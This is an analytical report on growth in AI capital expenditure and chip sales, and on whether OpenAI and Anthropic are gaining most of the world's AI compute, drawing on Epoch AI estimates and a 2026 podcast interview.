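# Compounding returns to AI compute and the largest labs' growing share of AI spending

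## The claim and the quantities it concerns

Compute is the computing power available for AI work. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the hundred thousand. Developers need it for training models, for the many experiments that precede a training run, and for inference, which means running a finished model for customers or the developer's own staff. The developers of the most capable general models are called frontier labs: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Most of the chips belong to the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

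On 25 August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview with Dylan Patel (no relation), the founder of SemiAnalysis, which researches chips and data centres. Dylan Patel puts capital expenditure on AI at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028, and says Anthropic and OpenAI are taking "an increasing percentage of this". He says they get about a third of the compute that comes online in 2026 and, on contracts already signed, will get 40 to 50% of what comes online in 2027. If the trend continues, he expects them to control "most of the usable flops in the world" by the end of 2028 (flops are the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform). His explanation is that they earn more from compute than anyone else does. Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million a year per megawatt of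 capacity serving customers, while the usual rent is $10 to $15 million, so it can outbid its competitors.

At that point Dylan Patel says he sees nothing stopping the trend. Later he names quite a few things that might, including regulation, models that the labs hold back for safety reasons, and the rising price of compute. He calls the most expansive version, 100 gigawatts for the two labs by 2028, very aggressive.

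### Four propositions

The interview moves quickly between the propositions that total spending on AI compute is growing fast, that the largest labs' share of it is growing, that the return on compute pays for the next purchase of compute, and that all this ends in an intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress whose growth rate rises because AI systems improve AI systems. Any of the first three could be true without an intelligence explosion.

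In February 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI, projected that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would be $155.1 billion in the first quarter. The actual figure was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The hyperscalers had quadrupled their spending since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, but the growth was steady enough that a forecast from the existing trend was within 1% of the actual figure. If the growth rate were rising, such a forecast should be too low.

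A rising share does not require accelerating growth either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use each year, while the world total triples. At these constant growth rates, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If anything, the labs' growth must slow at the end, when others have little compute left for them to take.

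Under the reinvestment proposition, spending compounds because its proceeds fund more spending, but this doesn't require increasing returns. Suppose a lab spends 100 on compute, gets back two for every one it spent, and puts all of it into the next round. Its spending doubles each round, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, at a constant rate of return. If the return instead falls from 2 to 1.8 to 1.6, spending still compounds, to 200, 360 and 576, but its growth slows from 100% to 80% to 60% a round. The growth rate rises only if the return rises, say from 2 to 2.2 to 2.4.

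Anthropic's accounts for 2026 contain a real case of the slowing kind. In the third quarter the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than in the whole first half of the year. Its revenue also grew, but its revenue per dollar of that spending fell over the same quarter from $2.08 to $1.72, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Anthropic blamed the drop in its margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

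Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the ratio had risen a long way before that, from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025. But even a rising ratio would not be enough to show an explosion. A company can get more revenue out of each dollar of compute by raising prices, by finding customers who value the product more, or by serving paying users ahead of its own researchers, and none of those requires an AI system to do AI research. The money for the next purchase also doesn't have to come from profit. Dwarkesh Patel's blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, published a month before the interview, repeats an industry joke that the point of inference revenue is to persuade investors to pay for more compute.

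The speakers call the explosion RSI, for recursive self-improvement, and Dwarkesh Patel is fairly careful to distinguish it from concentration. He thinks of a lab's compute as a workforce, measured by the number of AI workers of a given ability that the lab could run at once. He estimates that this number grows about tenfold a year, as labs add compute and find ways to reach the same ability with less of it, and he says that this growth alone would concentrate the world's labour in a few companies. With RSI, he guesses, the number might grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold a year. The explosion claim depends on growth rising from tenfold to at least a hundredfold a year, and evidence for the tenfold trend doesn't establish that increase.

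### What the measures count

The interview's main sentence moves from dollars of capital expenditure to a share of new compute, and then to a share of all compute in operation. These are different quantities, and switching between them causes much confusion.

Dylan Patel's claim is about who uses AI compute, which differs from who owns it. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that the five American hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly everything, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). When Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built in Memphis, Anthropic's share of the compute in use rose, but its share of the compute owned did not change, and the deal added no chips to the world's total.

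Counting compute by who uses it still leaves some cases unclear. Customers can reach Anthropic's models through Bedrock, a service that Amazon runs on its own machines, and Dylan Patel counts that capacity as Anthropic's. Epoch AI does too, because Anthropic pays for the machines and books all the revenue. But Epoch AI does not count the capacity on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models as OpenAI's, because OpenAI did not pay for it and booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says such choices may change its estimates by 10 to 25%.

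Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends in a year on chips, buildings and other assets that last several years. Compute spending is what a lab pays in a year to rent or run the machines it uses. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, the SemiAnalysis analysts Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimate that each gigawatt of capacity requires about $50 billion of capex. At the usual rent, the same gigawatt costs a lab $10 to $15 billion a year. The same capacity therefore appears as one large sum in the owner's accounts and as a smaller annual sum in the lab's.

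Dividing a lab's compute spending by hyperscaler capex does not give a meaningful share, because it compares a year's rent with the cost of building capacity. In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, which is 6 or 7% of the $770 billion that Epoch AI projects for hyperscaler capex that year. But $50 billion rents somewhere between 3.3 and 5 gigawatts for a year, and building that much would take roughly $170 to $250 billion of capex.

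The same mistake appears in a question Dwarkesh Patel asked his guest in an earlier interview in 2026. Four big technology companies were planning $600 billion of capex, which at yearly rental prices would cover close to 50 gigawatts, far more than anyone was switching on. Dividing by the purchase price instead gives 12 gigawatts, which closes most of the gap. Patel supposed that the money must be paying for later years, and some of it is, because companies have to order turbines and put up buildings well ahead of the chips.

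Gigawatts measure how much power the equipment can draw. They are convenient because companies and utilities use them, but a gigawatt of new chips can do much more computation than a gigawatt of old ones. Epoch AI therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the 1,979 trillion of Nvidia's H100. In 2025 OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its compute in H100e more than quadrupled.

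Estimates of how much better the new chips are differ. By the specifications in Epoch AI's documentation, Nvidia's GB200 delivers about 1.8 times as many H100e per watt as the H100. Dylan Patel says the newest chips deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. The two figures may not contradict each other, because he has later chips in mind as well as Nvidia's, and H100e is based on specifications that can miss gains in real work. Still, his "usable flops" is a looser measure than H100e, and it gives a higher figure for whoever holds the newest machines.

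The most important distinction for the claim is between the stock, which is all the compute in operation at a given date, and additions, which are the compute newly installed during a year. The one-third and the 40 to 50% are shares of additions, while "most of the usable flops" is a share of the stock. When the stock grows fast, the labs' share of it approaches their share of additions quickly, but not immediately. Suppose two labs use 15 of the world's 100 units of compute. The stock triples, as Epoch AI estimates the real one did in 2025, and the labs take a third of the 200 new units. They now have about 82 of 300 units, or 27%. If the stock triples again and the labs take half the additions, their share reaches 42%.

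If the two labs in this example start with less than half of the world's compute and take exactly half of everything new, their share will get closer to 50% but never exceed it. Better chips make the old stock matter less, but they don't change this limit as long as everyone else is buying them too. To hold most of the world's compute by the end of 2028, the two labs would have to take about 54% of that year's additions. That share isn't extreme, but it is more than the 40 to 50% that Dylan Patel reports as signed for 2027.

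Chips start running some time after they are sold. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. For the same amount of lab compute, assuming two quarters instead of one raises the labs' share by a third.

Revenue can be measured as booked revenue, which is what a company records over a period, or as a run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. The two differ when a company grows during the year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion over 2025. Its booked revenue for the year was about $4.6 billion and its compute bill was $7.33 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders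 the Upper Hand* (2026), which cites Reuters' reporting on the company's draft filing. Dividing the year-end run rate by that bill would suggest that Anthropic earned $1.23 for each dollar it spent on compute, but its booked revenue was only 63 cents per dollar.

### Where the numbers come from

SemiAnalysis sells a data-centre model that covers more than 6,500 structures and lists the end customer for each megawatt. Someone would need that sort of information to say that a third of new compute goes to two labs, but SemiAnalysis offers its models only to institutional customers, so outsiders can't check the interview's figures against them. It also does consulting and due diligence for what it calls "the people deploying capital". Such clients would notice a forecast that was badly wrong, which gives SemiAnalysis some reason to be accurate. But they are also more likely to want forecasts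 if the build-out is enormous, and Dylan Patel tends to give high estimates. In October 2026, when Kantrowitz asked him about a chart of AI investment as a share of GDP in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*, Patel said the numbers were too low.

Epoch AI publishes its data for free, along with its methods and error ranges. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That estimate starts from the gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

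Anthropic's compute is harder to estimate. Its filing for a public share offering gives revenue, compute spending and enough detail to estimate how much of the compute serves customers, but no gigawatts and no breakdown by type of chip, as Tom's Hardware notes. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, but its own filing is confidential. Comparing the two labs therefore requires converting dollars into chips for Anthropic and watts into chips for OpenAI. For Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own total. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's possible explanations include that Anthropic's chips were cheaper, that much of its capacity arrived late in the year, and that the two sets of accounts count different things.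 Epoch AI also allows for more error in the memo's figure than in the capacity OpenAI disclosed for itself, because the memo is one company's estimate of a rival and may be biased.

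## How fast total AI spending and computing power have grown

Capital expenditure is the best-documented measure of the build-out because the hyperscalers publish it every quarter. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the five companies' total at nearly $500 billion in 2025, having grown about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. On that trend, they would spend $770 billion in 2026. The same trend gives about $450 billion for 2025, $270 billion for 2024 and $160 billion for 2023.

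Press reports usually leave Oracle out. Tom's Hardware reports that the other four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 and, as of their first-quarter results, planned to spend $725 billion in 2026. The company forecasts in 劉's *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, a Taiwanese report on those results, add up to between $695 billion and $725 billion, so the Tom's Hardware figure for 2026 is at the top of the forecast range.

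By the end of October, the four companies planned to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally of their spending. Amazon had raised its plan from about $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its plan from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. But Microsoft had cut its plan from $190 billion to $170 billion, and it attributed the last $5 billion of the cut to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. The total has therefore risen only slightly since April, after a much larger increase from about $640 billion in January.

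| Year | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | The same four plus Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | about $160 billion (trend) |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | about $270 billion (trend) |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | nearly $500 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (company forecasts) | $770 billion (trend) |

Oracle may not explain the whole gap between the columns, because companies define capex differently. Some include finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat as purchases on credit. Epoch AI used company filings to add up cash spending and new finance leases for all five companies. Amazon's forecast of $220 billion covers cash only. Meta's figure includes the principal it repays on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). A leased building therefore enters Meta's capex gradually but Epoch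 AI's count all at once.

In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. That is faster than the 70% trend, and the forecasts for the full year also imply growth of 76 to 80%. It would be tempting to call this acceleration, but some of the extra money is paying for higher prices. Meta attributed its increase in the spring mainly to dearer components and the cost of building data centres, and a shortage of memory chips was raising hardware costs for everyone. The forecasts also leave only about $205 to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly what the four spent in the third. (The subtraction is approximate, since Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases in the quarterly figures.)

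### What the trillion-dollar totals include

Dylan Patel put 2026 spending on AI chips and data centres at a little over $1 trillion, and Epoch AI expects it to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. These estimates include all buyers. The hyperscaler totals leave out other buyers, such as SpaceXAI, the smaller cloud company CoreWeave and Chinese firms, as well as some construction that others fund for the hyperscalers. Meta, for example, is funding 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the sites when they are ready.

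On the other hand, the hyperscaler totals include spending unrelated to AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to other parts of the company. Many of the cloud business's customers don't use AI either.

A rough calculation suggests that the two kinds of total are compatible. The five hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute. If they also account for 71% of AI spending, and all of their $770 billion goes to AI, the world total is about $1.08 trillion. If 85% of it goes to AI, the total is about $920 billion. The calculation is rough partly because Google and Amazon pay less for chips they design themselves than other companies pay Nvidia.

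Epoch AI's trillion is an annual rate rather than a calendar-year total. An annual rate reaches a trillion sooner when spending is rising. The four companies' third-quarter spending works out to $840 billion a year. The total also depends on which hyperscalers are counted. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* gives $142 billion for hyperscale operators in the third quarter of 2025, when the four largest spent about $114 billion.

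Another trillion-dollar figure is for what the four companies alone might spend in 2027, for all purposes. Fitzgerald thinks it likely, and The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that Wall Street forecasts could put the companies above it. Going from $730 billion to $1 trillion would still mean slower growth, at only 37%. At 70%, they would spend about $1.24 trillion.

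Dylan Patel's own totals also imply a slowdown, unless his "more than $2 trillion" in 2028 means well above $2 trillion. Doubling from $1 trillion in two years requires growth of about 41% a year, while 70% a year would bring the total close to $3 trillion. Slower growth in capex wouldn't be surprising, since hyperscalers' operating cash flow has been growing only about 23% a year, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

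### How much compute has been sold

Capex is a poor guide to compute when prices and chips change this quickly. The main public source on chips is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of these companies don't say how many chips they sell, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) infers the numbers from other evidence. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by estimated prices. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them.

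There is less evidence on Amazon's Trainium chips. Two campuses built for Anthropic hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, which You and colleagues judge to be around half of all those deployed. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts and officials, whose figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. In most of the database's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The database leaves out some smaller chipmakers and doesn't subtract retired chips, although retirements make little difference when most chips are less than two years old.

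The entries add up to about 117,000 H100e sold in the first quarter of 2023 and 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. For 2023 they cover only Nvidia and Google, which made nearly all the chips then. When Epoch AI released the database in January 2026, it put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. The later figure of 20 million includes the remaining 2025 sales. Even the chips in the first total would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice the average consumption of New York City, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double the power a data centre needs.

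Epoch AI first fitted a single trend to chip sales and found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 it estimated that growth in quarterly sales, measured in computing power, had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the compute sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. There is some sign of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant, and it may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin, ships in volume.

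New compute has grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023, while growth in hyperscaler spending has stayed near 70%. An intelligence explosion could still begin in software without showing up in chip sales. But anyone who cites the hardware build-out as a sign that growth is speeding up has to explain why growth in compute sales has slowed.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, the most recent quarter with a published figure for a single chip line. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter, and because the newer TPUs are also more powerful, their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100e. Growth over the year, however, matched the trend for all chips, at 2.5 times the roughly 0.8 million H100e of TPU sales that the database lists for the same quarter of 2025.

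### Converting dollars into compute

The amount of compute bought each year grows with both spending and price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, so the two growth factors are multiplied. In May 2026 Epoch AI used a historical improvement in price-performance of about 30% a year. At that rate, if spending rose 70% in a year, buyers would get about 2.2 times as much compute as the year before (1.7 × 1.3).

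The actual increase in 2025 was larger, even though chip spending grew more slowly than the formula assumes. Data-centre operators installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to chip spending of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Spending therefore rose 63% in 2025, so each dollar must have bought about 65% more compute than in 2024.

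The 30% figure was evidently too low for the period. In a newer analysis that weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improved by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Without adjusting for inflation, the rate is 45%, which is the right one to combine with capex because companies report capex in current dollars. Multiplying capex growth of 1.7 times a year by 1.45 gives about 2.5, which agrees with the growth in chip sales since 2024.

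Price-performance improves unevenly. From 2023 to the middle of 2024 it rose only 6% a year, because most of the money was still going to the H100 and its close relatives. Then it roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Averaged over each year's purchases, performance per dollar rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025. If spending grew 70% in a year, buyers would add 1.8 times as much new compute as the year before with a 6% gain in price-performance, and more than three times as much with a 91% gain. A jump in compute when Rubin arrives therefore wouldn't by itself mean that the long-run trend had steepened.

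The 91% is higher than the 65% that the installation figures imply, partly because Epoch AI's price-performance series counts chips when they are sold, while the 2.7 counts installed chips. The two series also measure performance differently. In H100e, which uses 8-bit operations, both versions of the Blackwell chip count as about 2.5 H100s. In the price-performance series, the newer version scores about a third higher per dollar, probably because that series also counts speed at lower precision.

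Another weakness of multiplying capex by the price-performance of chips is that much capex isn't spent on chips. The $196 billion spent on chips in 2025 was a worldwide total, while the five hyperscalers alone had capex of nearly $500 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, about 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to data centres, which may last seven to 40 years, and 65% went to servers and networking equipment, which last about six. If buildings or memory take up a larger share of the budget, 70% more capex will buy less than 2.5 times as much compute.

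### Why the stock can outgrow purchases

The stock of compute tripled in 2025, although new installations were only 2.7 times those of 2024. This is because the stock's growth depends on how large the additions are relative to what was already there. If the stock ended 2025 at 20 million H100e, it began the year at about 6.7 million and gained 13.3 million. Dividing that gain by 2.7 gives additions of about 4.9 million in 2024, on top of an opening stock of 1.8 million. The stock therefore grew about 3.7 times in 2024, faster than in 2025.

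The opening stock was so small because sales had risen sharply in 2023. As the stock grows relative to annual sales, its growth rate falls towards that of sales. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will total about 33 million H100e and bring the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute capacity was growing 2.6 times a year, which fits this pattern if the figure refers to the stock.

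It found that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) had grown 4.6 times over the same period. New chips seem to be improving more at this kind of work than their 8-bit specifications suggest. This lends some support to Dylan Patel's preference for "usable flops", at least for inference.

### Who owns the compute

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated as the total has grown. The five hyperscalers held 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million H100s, with TPUs making up almost 4 million of that. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute rented abroad.

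Other owners kept buying while the hyperscalers' share rose from 63 to 71%. The shares and the sales database together imply that the hyperscalers' holdings grew about ninefold, from roughly 1.6 million H100e to 14 million, and everyone else's grew about sixfold, from 0.9 million to nearly 6 million.

We can't tell from these figures whether the frontier labs' share has grown, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. When Google buys another 100,000 chips, it can rent them to Anthropic, rent them to a bank, or use them to recommend YouTube videos. The hyperscalers' share of ownership rises by the same amount in each case, but Anthropic gets more compute only in the first. Google and Meta also have their own frontier labs, but they don't necessarily give those labs all the chips they own.

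The hyperscalers' share of compute ownership may soon fall in Epoch AI's data, even as Anthropic's use of compute grows. Epoch AI (2026) has so far counted every TPU as Google's and every Trainium chip as Amazon's. But Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers, and Epoch AI has yet to include those sales and credit the chips to their buyers.

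## How much of the world's AI compute the largest labs use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute available to five frontier labs for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips. A chip that a lab rents but leaves idle still counts. The labs disclose very different information, so the estimates range from fairly solid to close to guesswork.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

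OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity year by year. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI hasn't said which chips it was using, so Epoch AI has to estimate the mix to convert these figures to H100e. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and mostly rents them for several years at a time, so the chips it added in a given year probably resemble what Nvidia sold that year. Epoch AI therefore divides each year's new capacity among Nvidia's chips according to that year's sales.

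An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws about 1.45 kilowatts. A newer Blackwell GB200 draws about 2.1 kilowatts but provides as much compute as two and a half H100s. A megawatt of H100s therefore provides about 690 H100e, and a megawatt of GB200s about 1,210. As OpenAI added newer chips, its average rose from about 515 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023 to about 920 two years later. Its total compute grew over the same period from 103,000 H100e to 386,000 and then to 1.74 million, a 17-fold increase, while its power capacity grew a little less than tenfold.

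The largest doubt is whether the gigawatts refer to the power that the computing equipment can draw or to the power of the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they refer to the computing equipment alone. If OpenAI meant the whole facility, it had only a little over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. Another doubt is how long chips take to go into use after they are sold. Blackwell chips only started selling around the end of 2024, so a longer delay would mean that fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Blackwells.

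### The other four labs

The estimate for Anthropic starts from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to its investors. According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the memo argued that OpenAI's lead was widening, so any bias in the figure would probably understate Anthropic's capacity.

Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Trainium2 provides about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for the others, so the estimate of Anthropic's compute depends on Trainium2's share of the fleet. Epoch AI puts that share at about half, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e. Raising the share from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate by only 15%, so this isn't the main uncertainty. As a check, Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic was also renting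 other chips from Amazon and Google.

Google and Meta don't publish how much of their compute goes to their frontier labs. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that 69% of it was running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. That half includes capacity rented to outside customers, but it also runs Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models, for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's research and models take 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. That averages to 46% of Google's running compute, or about 1.58 million H100e.

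Some evidence suggests that a number of this size is reasonable. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 under a heading that mostly covers shared AI research, while OpenAI's research and development cost $19 billion. DeepMind also pays much less for its compute, since it mainly uses Google's own chips and no cloud company adds a profit margin. But Google also uses the same chips for many other things, such as search, translation and advertising. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind takes about 40% of all Google's compute. If half of the total goes to the cloud business, that would leave only a tenth for everything else inside Google, including the consumer version of Gemini. Either the two figures measure different things or one of them is wrong. Epoch AI's own range for DeepMind's share is about a third to two-thirds.

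Meta's compute is hard to divide for a similar reason. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running, and it uses many of them for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see and are now large AI models themselves. In early 2025 Meta said that most of the year's capex would go to its core business, which includes recommenders. But capex also pays for things other than AI. If those things took 30% of it, recommenders could have received as little as 30% of the AI part. Later in 2025 Meta hired heavily for Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI's assumption, which it calls "vibe-sy", is that the lab gets roughly half of Meta's chips, with a range from 33% to 81%.

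SpaceXAI's compute is much easier to estimate, because its parent company has published chip counts for the two Colossus data centres. These sites had about 554,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI adds about 60,000 for other sites and rented machines. Epoch AI's September table gives a median of 615,000. Its documentation gives 635,000, and there Epoch AI allows for a one-in-three chance that some of the next batch of chips was already running.

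The table shows Epoch AI's September medians and 90% intervals for the end of 2025, and its less certain medians for the end of 2024.

| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
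| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI has the highest estimate, but its interval overlaps so much with DeepMind's that either lab could have had more compute. The order has probably changed since the end of 2025. Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e when it rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, nearly a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025. Its largest Amazon campus, in Indiana, added around 200,000 more in the first half of 2026. SpaceXAI gave up Colossus 1 but still had about 1.1 million H100e in the middle of 2026 because SpaceX was building quickly. Epoch AI has not published equivalent estimates for the end of 2026.

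### Shares of the world total

The medians for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about 2.9 million H100e, and those for all five labs add up to about 6.1 million. The labs' share of the world's compute depends on how many of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running.

| World total, end of 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | All five labs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e sold | 15% | 31% |
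| 16 million running (installation takes one quarter) | 18% | 38% |
| 12 million running (installation takes two quarters) | 24% | 51% |

The shares in the last row are a bit too high because they are calculated with a longer installation time for the world than for the labs. If chips take two quarters to install, Google and Meta also have fewer of them running, and OpenAI has fewer Blackwells. A rough adjustment using the ranges in Epoch AI's documentation lowers OpenAI and Anthropic together to about 2.5 million H100e, or 21% of the 12 million, and the five labs to about 5.2 million, or 44%. The shares in the first row are too low because they are calculated by comparing chips that the labs were using with a total that includes chips in storage.

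Errors in the labs' figures affect their estimated share about as much as errors in the world total. If the errors for OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, a 90% interval for their combined compute is roughly 2.3 to 3.6 million H100e, or 15 to 23% of a world total of 16 million. For the five labs, the interval is roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million, or a third to just under half.

The five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of how the rest was used, but its candidates include smaller developers of language models, companies that run models anyone can download, recommender systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to take over much of this capacity, or of what replaces it, before they used most of the world's compute.

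### Models served through Amazon and Microsoft

The 18% for OpenAI and Anthropic includes Anthropic's models on Amazon's Bedrock service but not OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A lab can be both a customer and a supplier of a cloud company. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's chips and cloud, while Amazon sells Anthropic's models to its own business customers.

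Anthropic's sales through other companies' clouds used fairly little compute in 2025. Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million that year as their share of the revenue from these sales. The partners reportedly receive about half of the gross margin (the revenue left after the cost of running the models), so their share is probably 20 to 40% of the revenue. From this, Epoch AI estimates that customers spent roughly $1 billion on Anthropic's models through these clouds. That was over a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, but serving these customers took only about 10% of its compute because most of its compute went to research and training.

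If we left that 10% out, the two labs' share of the 16 million would fall from about 18.3% to 17.6%. If we kept it and added Microsoft's capacity for OpenAI's models, the share would rise to about 21%, assuming Microsoft uses a quarter as much compute for those models as OpenAI uses itself. A quarter is Epoch AI's high estimate in its documentation. In May, Epoch AI had allowed for as much as half, which would bring the share to 24%.

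We have good reason to leave Microsoft's capacity out when we ask what OpenAI can reinvest. Under the contracts, OpenAI can't move those machines to research, and since a renegotiation in April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. But those machines do count toward the share of the world's compute that runs OpenAI's models.

For Anthropic, the 10% figure may already be out of date. In early 2026, OpenAI claimed that its own accounting rules would cut Anthropic's $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion. Epoch AI infers from this that OpenAI thought somewhat more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came through other companies' platforms.

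### Whether the share has grown

The evidence for a rising share comes mostly from 2025, when OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5 times while the stock of chips sold worldwide tripled. In 2024, both grew about 3.7 times. OpenAI had about 6% of all the compute sold to date at the end of both 2023 and 2024, and about 9% at the end of 2025. The 2024 comparison is uncertain because the 0.2 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for 2023 is rounded. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, so OpenAI's compute could have grown much faster or slower than the world's in 2024.

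Anthropic seems to have grown even faster in 2025, by 5.7 times, and its combined share with OpenAI rose from about 9% of all compute sold to about 15%. Part of this increase could come from a change of method. Epoch AI based its estimate for the end of 2025 on the gigawatts in OpenAI's memo, but there is no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it based that estimate on Anthropic's spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which suggests an annual rate of about $3.6 billion at the end of 2024. At an estimated rental price of $1.95 per H100e per hour, that pays for 209,000 H100e.

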